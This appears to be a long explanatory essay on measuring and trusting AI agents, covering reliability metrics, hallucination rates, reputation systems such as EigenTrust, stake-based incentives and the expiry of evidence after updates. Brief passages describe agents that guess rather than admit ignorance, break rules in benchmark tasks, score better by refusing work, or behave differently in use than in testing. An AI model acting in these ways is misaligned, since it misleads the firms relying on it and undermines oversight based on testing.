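In Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, compliance is 0.949 and mildness is 0.375, which are 0.051 and 0.625 short of 1. Multiplying these two shortfalls gives 0.032, and subtracting that from 1 gives a safety score of 0.968.

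### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy improved greatly over two years, but reliability improved only slightly. Across the 15 models, average accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. That score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. On GAIA, Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors.

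That comparison is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems, because a poor agent can score well on some of these metrics. The model with 17% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, the fifth highest, which it can reach only by failing most tasks every time. It also scores 0.92 for robustness, which measures how much of its low accuracy it keeps. Since even a poor agent can get a high reliability score, the score has little room to rise. The individual metrics are better evidence.

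Discrimination is the weakest of them. On Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.52 for discrimination on τ-bench, so its confidence hardly separates its successes from its failures. Its predictability score is still 0.82, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. The model completed 80.8% of the tasks. If it had reported 80.8% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.84, even though that would not help anyone tell which tasks it was likely to fail.

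Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on τ-bench falls from 82% to about 69%, a ratio of 0.84, when GPT-4o rewrites the instructions with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. Its overall robustness score is still 0.94 because it handles tool faults and new data formats almost perfectly. The 0.84 is more relevant to a firm whose suppliers all write differently.

The high scores for tool faults may be partly due to how the test is designed. The test injects a fault into 20% of calls, but the published procedure then retries each faulty call up to three times. Given the procedure's recovery probabilities, the agent has to handle a fault in only about 2% of calls.

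Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. All 15 models were better at repeating the same mix of actions than at repeating them in the same order, and the varying order makes their work harder to audit.

An agent's profile can also change with the kind of work. On Princeton's *Agent* page, GPT-5.5 has a consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA. The study used two benchmarks, with a single software set-up for each, so it can't establish how any of these models would score on other work, such as paying invoices.

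Faulty tests can also make an agent look untrustworthy. When the answer key is wrong, an agent that is right and confident looks overconfident. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictability is 0.56 on all 50 tasks and 0.78 on those 26.

These dimensions need separate measurement because two agents with equal accuracy can need quite different safeguards, like the two that each got 60% of invoices right. Rabanser and colleagues accept that separate measurement would be unnecessary for an agent capable enough never to fail. They also accept that consistency isn't always desirable. For example, a firm that asks for slogan ideas wants different ones each time.

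### Guessing

Newer and more capable models still differ greatly in whether they admit ignorance. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. A model's "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions it couldn't answer correctly on which it guessed instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59%. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, late October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort, but the gaps are too wide for that difference to matter much.

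In the October results, Carbon scored nine points above Argon on the firm's overall index but guessed nearly three times as often. A buyer who saw only the index would have no reason to suspect this. For a purchasing agent, the guessing could matter more than the nine points. If an invoice lacks an account number, the firm wants the agent to ask for it rather than make one up.

The rate is a poor guide on its own, however, because it covers only the questions a model gets wrong or declines. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest is wrong on about 6% of all questions. One that answers 40% correctly and gives wrong answers to 11% of the rest is wrong on about 7%. The second model is more likely to decline a question it can't answer correctly, but its user sees slightly more errors.

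Ordinary tests encourage guessing. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank, any guess is worth making. But when a wrong payment costs 19 times what a correct one gains, an agent should act only if it is more than 95% sure. Pan and colleagues would change the scoring so that an agent succeeds when it recognises that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person.

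### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because serious violations are rare, and rare events barely change an average. GPT-5.2, for example, has an overall reliability of 0.81 on τ-bench and broke a rule in about one task in twenty. Its safety score is 0.97, which is higher than its other three scores, so counting safety as a fourth equal part would raise its overall score to 0.85. A buyer would then think better of the agent because of a safety record that includes those violations.

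If the overall score leaves safety out, people may still read it as complete. In Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the model completes 20.5% of the tasks and breaks a rule in 64% of them, yet has an overall reliability of 0.70. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a hard constraint. A worse safety record counts against an agent however much it has improved elsewhere, much as a firm may refuse to risk an intolerable loss, even an unlikely one.

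However, the safety score is also an average. It weights the worst violations four times as heavily as the mildest, so one high-severity violation in 100 tasks gives the same score, 0.99, as four low-severity ones. For the firm, a wrong change of bank details costs about 5,000 times as much as a bad draft, so it would do better to count the serious violations and use its own estimates of what they cost.

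Even a record with no violations may be too short to show that an agent is safe. If an agent got through all 165 GAIA tasks without a violation, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it breaks a rule in fewer than about 2% of such tasks. By comparison, aviation authorities aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

### Averages, minimums and partial orders

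Equal weights are a choice, and the ranking can depend on it. Suppose the firm is comparing two agents, A and B.

| | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Equal weights | Predictability counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

B moves ahead once predictability weighs about 17% more than each of the other dimensions. Few people could say confidently that its weight should be 1.1 rather than 1.2.

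The firm can set better weights by considering how it will use the agent. Suppose the agent pays 1,000 invoices and gets 30 wrong, and the clerk has time to check the 100 payments with the lowest confidence scores. If the agent's confidence is uninformative, she will find about three of the mistakes and save £285, at £95 each. If its confidence separates good payments from bad ones well, she might find 24 and save £2,280. Predictability is therefore worth a lot to this firm for invoices, but very little for drafts that somebody reads anyway.

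A weighted average, unlike a set of minimum requirements, lets an agent make up for a weakness in one dimension with strength in another. If the firm requires at least 0.7 on every dimension, A fails on predictability and B just passes. At 0.75 both fail, and at 0.6 both pass, so the firm needs another rule to choose between them. Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimums for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real work.

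The more minimums the firm sets, the more likely a good agent is to fail one by chance. If a good agent has a 5% chance of falling below each of twelve minimums through measurement error, and the errors are independent, it has a 46% chance of failing at least one. The firm should probably set minimums only where a shortfall would do real damage.

A more cautious method uses no weights. It ranks one agent above another only if the first is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. This gives a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked, such as A and B, or two of Google's models on τ-bench.

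| Model | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Safety | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash tie for the highest overall reliability, but 3.1 Pro is more consistent and slightly more predictable, while 3.5 Flash is more robust and safer. Both rank above 2.5 Pro because they beat it on every dimension.

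The result for the two older models makes much less sense. Gemini 2.5 Pro is far more predictable and robust than 2.5 Flash, but it can't rank above Flash because it is 0.01 less consistent. With only 26 tasks, a gap of 0.01 is probably noise. Ignoring differences smaller than, for example, 0.03 would put 2.5 Pro ahead, but someone has to choose that margin. More dimensions make the problem worse. If scores on different metrics were unrelated, one agent would beat the other on all four dimensions in one pair out of eight, and on all twelve metrics in one pair out of 2,048. Real scores tend to rise together, so fewer pairs go unranked than these figures imply, but a long list of metrics will still leave many unranked.

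### When a single score is good enough

A single score is easier to use than many separate metrics. A marketplace may list hundreds of agents, and few buyers will study twelve metrics for each. An agent that has to hire another agent in a fraction of a second needs a rule that always gives an answer, and a partial order can leave two candidates unranked. A published formula that everyone has agreed on beforehand also makes people accountable, because it is much harder to pick a convenient metric afterwards. With twelve metrics to choose from, many sellers could find one on which their agent comes first, and a manager could justify almost any purchase.

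These are good reasons to combine the dimensions, and the firm has to combine them anyway, because it either lets the agent pay an invoice or doesn't. The break-even rule combines them into a single score, the average gain or loss per invoice. The firm can calculate this once it knows how often an agent fails, how much each kind of failure costs and how many failures the clerk will catch. For a firm that can afford the occasional loss, this score is the right one for the decision.

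A general reliability score is different because someone set its weights before knowing what the agent would do or who would check its work. It is accurate enough when one agent is better on every dimension, as Gemini 3.5 Flash is compared with 2.5 Flash, because any positive weights give the same order. It also works for drawing up a shortlist, where the worst result of a bad ranking is usually a wasted trial or an overlooked candidate. A buyer can test a ranking by changing the weights slightly. If the order flips, as it does for A and B, the score doesn't establish which agent is better.

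The strongest argument for a single score is accountability, but that argument weakens once sellers design agents around the formula. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can game their metrics. For example, a seller could raise outcome consistency by making its agent refuse every invoice that it sometimes gets wrong, since failing every time counts as perfectly consistent. That might help a firm with a spare clerk to handle the refused invoices, but the score would rise just as much for a firm without one, where those invoices would go unpaid.

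## Trust based on the reports of others

A firm that has never used an agent can ask another firm that has, or look up a rating that pools many users' reports. Its estimate of how trustworthy the agent is then depends on the people reporting as well as on the agent.

### Recommending and performing

Jøsang gives the example of Alice, who needs her car serviced and asks Bob to suggest a mechanic. Bob suggests Eric. Alice's trust in Bob's suggestion is referral trust, and Bob's trust in Eric's repairs is functional trust. Bob may not know how to repair a car. If Bob has to ask Claire, who knows Eric, then Claire's trust in Eric is functional trust and the earlier links in the chain are referral trust.

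A chain of trust breaks if the scopes of its links don't match. Suppose Alice relies on Bob as a babysitter, and Bob takes his car to Eric for repairs. That gives Alice no reason to leave her child with Eric, or even her car, because she never trusted Bob's judgement of mechanics. Jøsang requires the scope of the last link to fall within the scope of every earlier one. For example, Alice can use Bob's advice to find someone to change a wheel if she trusts his advice about mechanics in general, but if she trusts it only for wheels, she shouldn't use it to find someone to rebuild the engine.

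Hearsay causes a different problem, double counting. If two firms recommend an agent because a third firm praised it to both, a listener who adds up their reports counts the third firm's report twice. Jøsang therefore wants people to recommend only from first-hand experience, and to pass on anyone else's report unaltered.

### Discounting a report

Suppose a distributor is considering the purchasing agent and asks the firm that already uses it. The distributor has followed 20 of the firm's recommendations of office software, and 18 turned out well. In subjective logic, the distributor's opinion of the firm's recommendations, given as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, is (0.82, 0.09, 0.09). The firm's own opinion of the agent's work on invoices is (0.96, 0.02, 0.02).

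The usual discounting rule multiplies the firm's belief and disbelief by the distributor's belief in the firm, and turns everything else into uncertainty. If the distributor's opinion of the firm is (b₁, d₁, u₁) and the firm's opinion of the agent is (b₂, d₂, u₂), the distributor's opinion of the agent is

b = b₁b₂, d = b₁d₂, u = d₁ + u₁ + b₁u₂.

The result is (0.786, 0.016, 0.198). With a base rate of one half, the probability that the agent pays an invoice correctly is 0.89, which is below the required 0.95. The distributor's doubts about the firm add to its uncertainty about the agent rather than its disbelief, because praise from a bad adviser is not evidence that the agent is bad. With a base rate of 0.97, taken from similar agents, the probability would be 0.98.

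Each extra link weakens the report. If the distributor heard it through a go-between whose recommendations were equally reliable, the probability would fall to 0.82 at a base rate of one half.

The rule looks stranger when the opinion is converted back into counts, because the firm's 100 payments count as only about eight to the distributor, and a million would count as only about nine. That is reasonable if the distributor suspects the firm of lying, since a liar can invent a million payments as easily as a hundred. But if the firm sent a separate report for each of the 100 payments, and the distributor discounted each report before adding them up, they would count as 75. The same evidence shouldn't count for nine times as much just because it was split into separate reports. Škorić and colleagues proposed multiplying the counts by a fraction instead, which gives the same total whether the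 payments are reported together or separately, but doesn't limit how much an invented record can count.

### EigenTrust

When thousands of agents rate one another, nobody can trace every chain of ratings by hand. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003) presents a method that follows all the chains at once. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed it for file-sharing networks, where malicious users were offering fake files.

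Suppose three agents, A, B and C, hire one another and rate each job as good or bad.

| Rater | Ratings of A | Ratings of B | Ratings of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 9 good, 1 bad | 3 good, 1 bad |
| B | 5 good | – | 5 good |
| C | 6 good | 2 good, 4 bad | – |

Each agent first subtracts its bad ratings from its good ones to get a local score for each of the others. A gives B a score of 8 and C a score of 2. B gives A and C 5 each. C gives A 6 and B −2, which the method raises to 0.

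Each agent then divides its scores by their total, so that they add up to 1. A's scores become 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C, B's become 0.5 each for A and C, and C's become 1 for A and 0 for B. Without this step, a dishonest agent could give each of its friends a score of a million.

Finally, the method weights each agent's ratings by how much that agent is trusted. Each of the three agents starts with a third of the total trust. In each round, every agent divides its current share among the agents it has rated, in proportion to those ratings, so A receives half of B's share and all of C's.

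| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.267 | 0.233 |
| 2 | 0.367 | 0.400 | 0.233 |
| 3 | 0.433 | 0.293 | 0.273 |
| Final | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.250 |

Each round multiplies the list of shares by the table of normalised ratings, and the final list is that table's principal eigenvector, which gives the method its name. An agent's share in the final list is also the fraction of time someone would spend at that agent if they kept moving between agents, choosing each next one at random in proportion to the current agent's ratings.

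Friends who praise only one another can trap this wanderer. If B and C did so while A went on rating them as before, A's share would fall to 0 after one round. B and C would have all the trust and would swap shares in every round, so the calculation would never settle. Kamvar and colleagues therefore choose a few pre-trusted members, such as the network's designers, and send a fixed fraction a of all trust back to them in each round:

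new shares = (1 − a) × (shares passed on through ratings) + a × (shares of the pre-trusted).

If A is pre-trusted and a is 0.2, the calculation settles, but B and C still end up with 80% of the trust, because whatever A gives them keeps circulating between them. Their share drops to 0 only when A stops rating them positively. In a larger network, the honest members could also trust one another, so the damage would be smaller. The choice of pre-trusted members matters even when everyone is honest. With the original ratings, pre-trusting C would raise its share from 0.25 to 0.36 and move it from last place to second.

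Kamvar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated network of 63 well-behaved users, three of them pre-trusted. They added malicious users, who offered only fake files, until these made up 70% of the network. When the malicious users worked separately, about 10% of downloads were fake or faulty. Much of that came from honest mistakes, which spoiled 5% of downloads even with no malicious users. Kamvar and colleagues report that the method also worked well against colluding groups. But the test with separate attackers assumed that the scores were computed correctly. Members compute the scores and settle disagreements by majority vote, so a group with more than 40% of the members could falsify them.

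In another simulation, 20 honest users always downloaded from whoever had the highest score. One user supplied almost all the files, but it was a different user in each run, so the top score seems to have depended more on early luck than on quality. When users instead chose in proportion to the scores, with a 10% chance of trying someone whose score was zero, the busiest user supplied only 8% of the files.

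A 10% failure rate is tolerable for files because a user can delete a fake file and try again. The purchasing agent has to get 95% of invoices right, and the firm can't always recover a wrong payment.

### What one global score leaves out

An EigenTrust score can't be compared with a threshold such as 0.95, because it is a share of the total trust. A's share is 0.42, and the three agents' shares would add up to 1 even if all three were dishonest. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that a user who gives two others equal scores may consider both excellent or both mediocre.

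The amount of evidence also disappears, because A's scores of 8 and 2 become 0.8 and 0.2, just as scores of 800 and 200 would. Raising negative scores to 0 makes C's bad experience with B look the same as no experience.

B did nine jobs out of ten well for A but only two out of six for C. Perhaps C gave it harder work, or a different kind of work, or rated it unfairly. B's score of 0.33 doesn't show that A and C disagree, although a buyer would want to know why they do. Kamvar and colleagues suggest that users mix the global score with their own experience, which would help C avoid B but wouldn't help a newcomer who needs the kind of work that B does badly. TrustFlow therefore keeps a separate reputation for each topic.

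EigenTrust also merges referral trust with functional trust. Kamvar and colleagues assume that users who supply genuine files probably give honest ratings too. In one attack they describe, some members of a group exploit this assumption by supplying only genuine files and using the reputation they earn to vouch for other members who supply only fakes.

### Cheap identities

Reputation is also supposed to keep people honest, because a cheat loses future business. This works poorly if the reports are false. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) mentions an eBay buyer who, after a mix-up, received a cheque for more than he had paid and a request not to leave a negative comment. The site's founder had urged users to leave bad feedback when a seller deserved it, apparently because they were holding back for fear of getting some in return. One person can also open many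 accounts and have them praise one another, or abandon an account with a bad reputation and open a new one.

Friedman and Resnick analyse the last of these with a repeated game. In each round, the players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, they get 1 each, and if both cheat, they get 0. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but not who is using the name.

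If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and almost everyone cooperates. But when players can change names freely, a cheat can collect the payoff of 2 and return as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick's solution is a form of dues, in which a newcomer who meets a veteran has to cooperate while the veteran cheats with probability q.

The right value of q makes cheating just fail to pay. Cheating a cooperative veteran brings an extra 1. With probability 1 − α, the cheat is still in the game in the next round, this time as a newcomer. A newcomer loses 2q on average when it meets a veteran, which happens in a fraction 1 − α of meetings. It also misses the extra q that a veteran gets from meeting a newcomer, which happens in a fraction α of meetings. Together, these cost the cheat q(2 − α), so

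q = 1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α)).

If a tenth of the players leave after each round, veterans have to cheat newcomers 58% of the time. Most of these newcomers have done nothing wrong. Averaged over all players, the result is

1 − α / (2 − α),

compared with 1 if everyone cooperated. The loss is about 5% when a tenth of the players leave each round and 14% when a quarter do. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better. Distrust of newcomers is therefore part of the price of free names, however well anyone designs the rating system.

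They also find that having newcomers transfer value to veterans is more efficient than having them start with low-stakes games. By this reasoning, a new agent should do full-sized jobs at a discount. But in their model, reputation only motivates players and carries no information about skill. A buyer who starts a new agent on small jobs also learns whether it does good work, which may well be worth the inefficiency.

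An entry fee would discourage people from changing names, and no one would have to mistreat newcomers. But a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out poor, honest players. Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person a single, irreplaceable pseudonym for each community. An intermediary would check who was applying and certify the pseudonym without seeing it, much as someone can sign the outside of a sealed envelope and have carbon paper copy the signature onto the letter inside. For AI agents, the limit of one pseudonym would have to apply to owners, since one owner can create thousands of agents.

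### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

An agent with an excellent reputation may still have a reason to cheat. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation determines how much money clients entrust to it. In each period, the agent, or whoever controls it, either works honestly for a fee or steals what it can and starts again with a damaged reputation or a new identity. A better reputation increases the agent's future fees, but also the amount it can steal.

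Suppose, using figures from their simulations, that the owner earns a fee of 6% of the money the agent handles, could steal 70% of it, and values each period's income at 90% of the previous period's. A steady stream of fees is then worth ten times one period's fee. Suppose also that starting again costs £500, net of what the new identity will earn.

| Money handled per period | Value of all future fees | One theft | Gain from cheating, after the £500 |
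|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | £600 | £700 | −£400 |
| £5,000 | £3,000 | £3,500 | £0 |
| £10,000 | £6,000 | £7,000 | £500 |

This owner would be honest while the agent had a modest reputation and would cheat once its reputation was very good. Clients who trusted the agent with more money because of its long, clean record would be giving the owner a reason to steal from them.

The result depends on the figures. If θ is the share that the owner can steal, f is the fee and β is the value of next period's income relative to this period's, temptation grows with reputation when

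θ > f / (1 − β).

With β at 0.95 instead of 0.9, future fees would be worth 20 times one period's fee. Honest work on £10,000 would then be worth £12,000, compared with £7,000 for theft, and a better reputation would make honesty more attractive. The formula also assumes that reputation changes very slowly. When Gatta and colleagues let it change faster in simulations, temptation rose with reputation in some ranges and fell in others. They have no data from real markets, so nobody yet knows whether a better reputation makes theft more or less tempting for most agents' owners.

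A financial penalty can reverse the effect. Suppose the owner has to deposit 20% of the money the agent handles, and loses the deposit if the agent cheats. If the agent handles £10,000, the theft now brings £5,000 instead of £7,000. If tying up the deposit costs 3% of its value per period, honest work is worth £5,400, so cheating no longer pays even if starting again costs nothing. With these figures, temptation stops growing with reputation once the deposit exceeds about 14% of the money handled.

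Stakes also make honest work less profitable, and in the model an honest owner responds by putting less effort into quality. If tying up the stake is expensive, a larger one can increase the temptation to cheat for agents that handle a lot of money, though in the simplest version of the model it never makes an honest owner cheat. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. Someone also has to decide whether an agent has cheated, and an honest owner could lose its stake to a false accusation.

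A client can limit its own loss by capping how much it entrusts to the agent, whatever the agent's rating. This does little to reduce the owner's temptation to steal if the agent has many clients, because the owner could rob all of them on the same day.

The model also shows why a bad rating may be too mild a punishment. In the simulations, cheating was generally profitable in fewer situations when a cheat had to start again with no history than when it could keep its old identity with a lower rating. The old identity's long track record continued to attract business. Friedman and Resnick worry about cheats who take a new name to escape punishment, but the two results are compatible, because in both models honesty depends on how much a cheat loses by starting again.

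### Designs for AI agents

Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, uses reputation to decide which agents' votes should count most when a group of them maintains a shared body of knowledge. Each agent has a Beta score r, which rises when its contributions are accepted or its votes match the final decision. It also has an EigenTrust score t. Its voting weight is

w = γr + (1 − γ)t,

where γ sets the balance between the two, and a minimum and maximum limit the result. Newcomers get the minimum weight and can't review other agents' work. Established agents can review, and only the most trusted can dispute an entry that the group has already accepted.

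Without rescaling, the EigenTrust score would barely affect the weight unless γ is very small. A new agent's Beta score is 0.5, but EigenTrust scores add up to 1, so among 100 agents they average 0.01.

Johnson simulated 100 agents, including lazy ones that approved everything, malicious ones, and sycophants that copied the voter with the highest reputation. The table shows the share of accepted entries that were good.

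| Rules | 40% honest agents | 25% honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Simple majority vote | 79.1% | 74.0% |
| Full protocol without reputation | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Full protocol with votes visible | 74.4% | 72.1% |

Reputation helped more when there were fewer honest agents, but hiding votes until everyone had voted helped even more, partly because visible reputations gave the sycophants someone to copy. The simulation never triggered the protocol's sanctions, so it provides no evidence about them.

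Johnson also applied the rules to 1,670 notes from Community Notes, the programme in which users of X rate corrections to posts. Judged against the programme's own decisions, the protocol was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote for notes with 5 to 15 ratings, but 3.2 points less accurate for notes with more than 200. Reputation seems most useful when few people have given an opinion.

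The protocol rewards agents for agreeing with the eventual decision, so a biased majority would gain influence and become harder to outvote. Johnson admits that the argument for the protocol's stability is circular, since it assumes that honest agents already hold most of the voting weight. He also admits that someone could outvote the trusted agents by creating enough new ones, even if each new agent had only the minimum weight.

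Other designs rely less on what users report. Botao Hu and Helena Rong's *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (2025) compares reputation with several alternatives, including proof, stake and constraint. Gatta and colleagues cite it for the view that reputation is only one component of trust between agents and may need support from the others. For a firm choosing a purchasing agent, the alternatives would work roughly as follows.

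| Basis for trust | What it could offer the firm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Other users' experience of the agent | Whether the reports are honest and cover the same task |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of which program ran | Whether that program does the job well |
| Stake | Compensation, and a reason for the owner to be honest | Who decides that the agent has cheated |
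| Constraint | A limit on what the agent can spend or change | How often it makes mistakes within the limit |

Reputation and proof help the firm estimate how likely the agent is to succeed. A constraint reduces what the firm can lose, and so does a stake if the firm receives the forfeited money.

ERC-8004, a standard that developers proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in August 2025, uses three public registries. As Gatta and colleagues described it in October 2026, an identity registry gives each agent a permanent token and records which blockchain address controls it. A reputation registry stores clients' feedback, and a validation registry stores evidence such as cryptographic proofs.

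The reputation registry has no official formula for turning feedback into a score. This is less convenient than a single number, but it keeps much of the information that EigenTrust discards. A buyer can select the feedback on bank details, count it, and see whether the clients disagree. But the buyer still has to work out which clients are real. The identity registry doesn't settle this, because an address need not belong to a verified person. Someone who wants to abandon a bad reputation can also register another agent cheaply.

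Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that an agent's identity be tied to its underlying model, its measured behaviour, its cryptographic keys and the person responsible for it. They warn that an owner could otherwise build a good reputation and then secretly swap the model for a malicious one. Checks on the model and its behaviour address such swaps, but the link to a person probably does more to stop owners discarding bad reputations, because they can replace an agent's keys much more easily than their own identity.

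## Trust when the agent or its surroundings change

Changing an agent openly can make its record misleading, just as secretly swapping its model can. Most agents change openly and often, because their makers release new models and the firms that use them rewrite instructions and connect new tools. After a change, the firm has to decide how much of the purchasing agent's record of 98 correct payments out of 100 still applies.

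### What each kind of change spoils

The most obvious change is to the agent itself, meaning its model, instructions or tools. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about an AI system expires when the model, the tools or the documents it consults change. They want whoever runs the system to record every change and retest the parts it affects. If the firm gives the purchasing agent a new tool for reading scans, the agent's record with scanned invoices is in doubt, but its record with electronic ones is probably still good. A new model puts the agent's whole record in doubt. Some agents also store lessons from each job, so they change without anyone releasing an update. Pan and colleagues would treat each stored change as a new version and test it.

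A more capable model can be worse in some respects. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, guesses more often than the weaker Gemini 4 Argon, so a firm that moved from Argon to Carbon would have to discard what it had learned about how often its agent asks for help.

The surroundings can also change while the agent stays the same. Suppose the firm takes on German suppliers, who write one thousand euros as 1.000,00. The agent's record still holds for the old suppliers but is a poor guide to the new ones. Jøsang gives an example from online banking. Banks used to tell customers to look for a padlock in the browser as a sign of security, which persuaded many people to start banking online. Then criminals began setting up fake bank websites, and browsers displayed the padlock on those too. The encryption still worked, but customers now had to worry about who was at the other end.

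Finally, an agent may behave differently in use than it did in testing. Its test results, and perhaps its record of supervised work, are then unreliable evidence of how it will behave. This problem is hard to distinguish from the effect of a change in surroundings, because the inputs in real work nearly always differ from those in a test.

| What changes | Evidence it spoils | Evidence that survives |
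|---|---|---|
| The agent | Results from the parts the change affects | Results from the parts it leaves alone |
| The surroundings | Old results, as a guide to new kinds of case | Old results, as a guide to the old kinds of case |
| Behaviour between testing and use | Tests, and perhaps supervised work | Unsupervised work that someone checked afterwards |

The firm could run its 100 old invoices through each new version of the agent overnight and compare the results. That would be a good check on changes in the agent, but it wouldn't show how the agent handles German invoices, because none of the 100 are German. It would also be a fair test of unsupervised behaviour only if the agent couldn't tell the rerun from real work.

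### Forgetting old evidence

The firm won't always know that something has changed. A seller may update a model without notice, and thieves don't announce themselves. The forgetting factor that Jøsang and Ismail use works without any notice. It is a number between 0 and 1, written φ here, by which the firm multiplies its old counts each time a new result arrives. After a success, the counts r and s become

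φr + 1 and φs.

After a failure, the running totals r and s become φr and φs + 1. If φ is 1, all results count equally, and if φ is 0, only the latest result counts. The firm needs to store only these two totals.

With a factor φ of 0.98, a payment loses half its weight after about 34 more payments. The weights never add up to more than 1/(1 − φ), or 50, however long the record grows.

Suppose an update lowers the agent's reliability with invoices from 0.98 to 0.80. At £5 gained for each correct payment and £95 lost for each wrong one, the firm now loses £15 per payment on average. If it remembers all 98 successes and 2 failures, its estimate after n more payments will be, on average,

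(99 + 0.8n) / (102 + n).

This drops below the threshold of 0.95 after 15 payments, which cost the firm about £225. With a factor of 0.98, a long record at the same success rate would have settled at 49 successes and 1 failure. The average estimate after the update is then

(41 + 9 × 0.98^n) / 52,

which drops below 0.95 after 4 payments, at a cost of about £60.

The gap widens as the record gets longer. If the agent had paid 980 of 1,000 invoices correctly before the update, a firm that remembered everything would need 195 payments to notice the change and would lose about £2,900. A firm that used the forgetting factor would still need 4 payments.

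### What forgetting costs

Forgetting also limits how much trust an agent can earn. With a forgetting factor of 0.98, a perfect record counts as at most 50 successes, so the estimate never rises above 51/52, or 0.981. That is enough for invoices, but the agent needs 0.999 to change bank details unattended, and it can't reach that however long its perfect record.

ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, prove that a limit of this kind exists for every factor below 1. They note that Jøsang and Ismail ran simulations with factors of 0.9 and 0.7. They equate the certainty available at 0.9 with that from about eight ordinary observations, although their own formula gives ten.

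| Forgetting factor | Most evidence the record can hold | Highest possible estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 results | 0.813 |
| 0.9 | 10 results | 0.917 |
| 0.98 | 50 results | 0.981 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 results | 0.99900 |

Even with a factor of 0.999, the estimate would only just pass the threshold for unattended changes of bank details after about 6,200 changes without a mistake, or about 60 years at two changes a week.

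The limit of 0.981 is appropriate if the agent's behaviour really does shift every fifty cases or so, because no record could then show that it is right 999 times in 1,000. But if the agent never changes, forgetting old cases discards good evidence, as ElSalamouny and colleagues point out.

False alarms are a more common problem. With discounted counts of 49 and 1, a single wrong payment lowers the estimate from 0.962 to 0.943, and the agent then needs 11 correct payments to get back above 0.95. An agent that is right 98% of the time makes a mistake about once in 50 payments, so the firm would keep suspending an agent that had not changed. If the firm gave all 100 payments full weight, one more mistake would lower the estimate only to 0.961.

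Researchers have given little guidance on choosing the factor. ElSalamouny and colleagues cite Buchegger's suggestion of 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of results over which the trustee's behaviour should stay the same, but note that nobody has explained how to estimate m. An AI agent's update dates give at least a rough estimate. If the seller releases a new model every three months and the firm changes two suppliers' details a week, m is about 26 and the factor about 0.96.

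The usual formula has another weakness for rare tasks, because it discounts old results only when new ones arrive. Suppose the purchasing agent changes no bank details for a year, while its maker updates the model four times. The agent's eight successes keep their full weight, and the estimate stays at 0.90. The firm would do better to discount old results at every update, or every month.

### Looking for the moment of change

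The firm can also keep all past results until it has reason to think that something has changed, instead of forgetting at a steady rate. ElSalamouny and colleagues favour a hidden Markov model, in which an agent has several internal states, each with its own success rate. Nobody can observe the state directly, but the results make some states more plausible than others. In their example, the agent mostly succeeds in one state and has a 1% chance at each step of moving to a second, where it fails 95% of the time. The second state is less stable, so the agent produces long runs of successes broken by shorter runs of failures. They measured how far predictions based on forgetting depart from the ideal prediction for such an agent, and found that the gap depends heavily on how stable the agent is.

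A simpler test needs only a good success rate and a bad one, such as 0.98 and 0.80. A wrong payment is ten times as likely at the bad rate as at the good one, and a correct payment is 0.82 times as likely. The firm keeps a score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by 10 after each wrong payment and by 0.82 after each correct one, but never lets it fall below 1. If the score reaches 50, the firm stops the agent and investigates. Two wrong payments with at most three correct ones between them are enough to reach 50.

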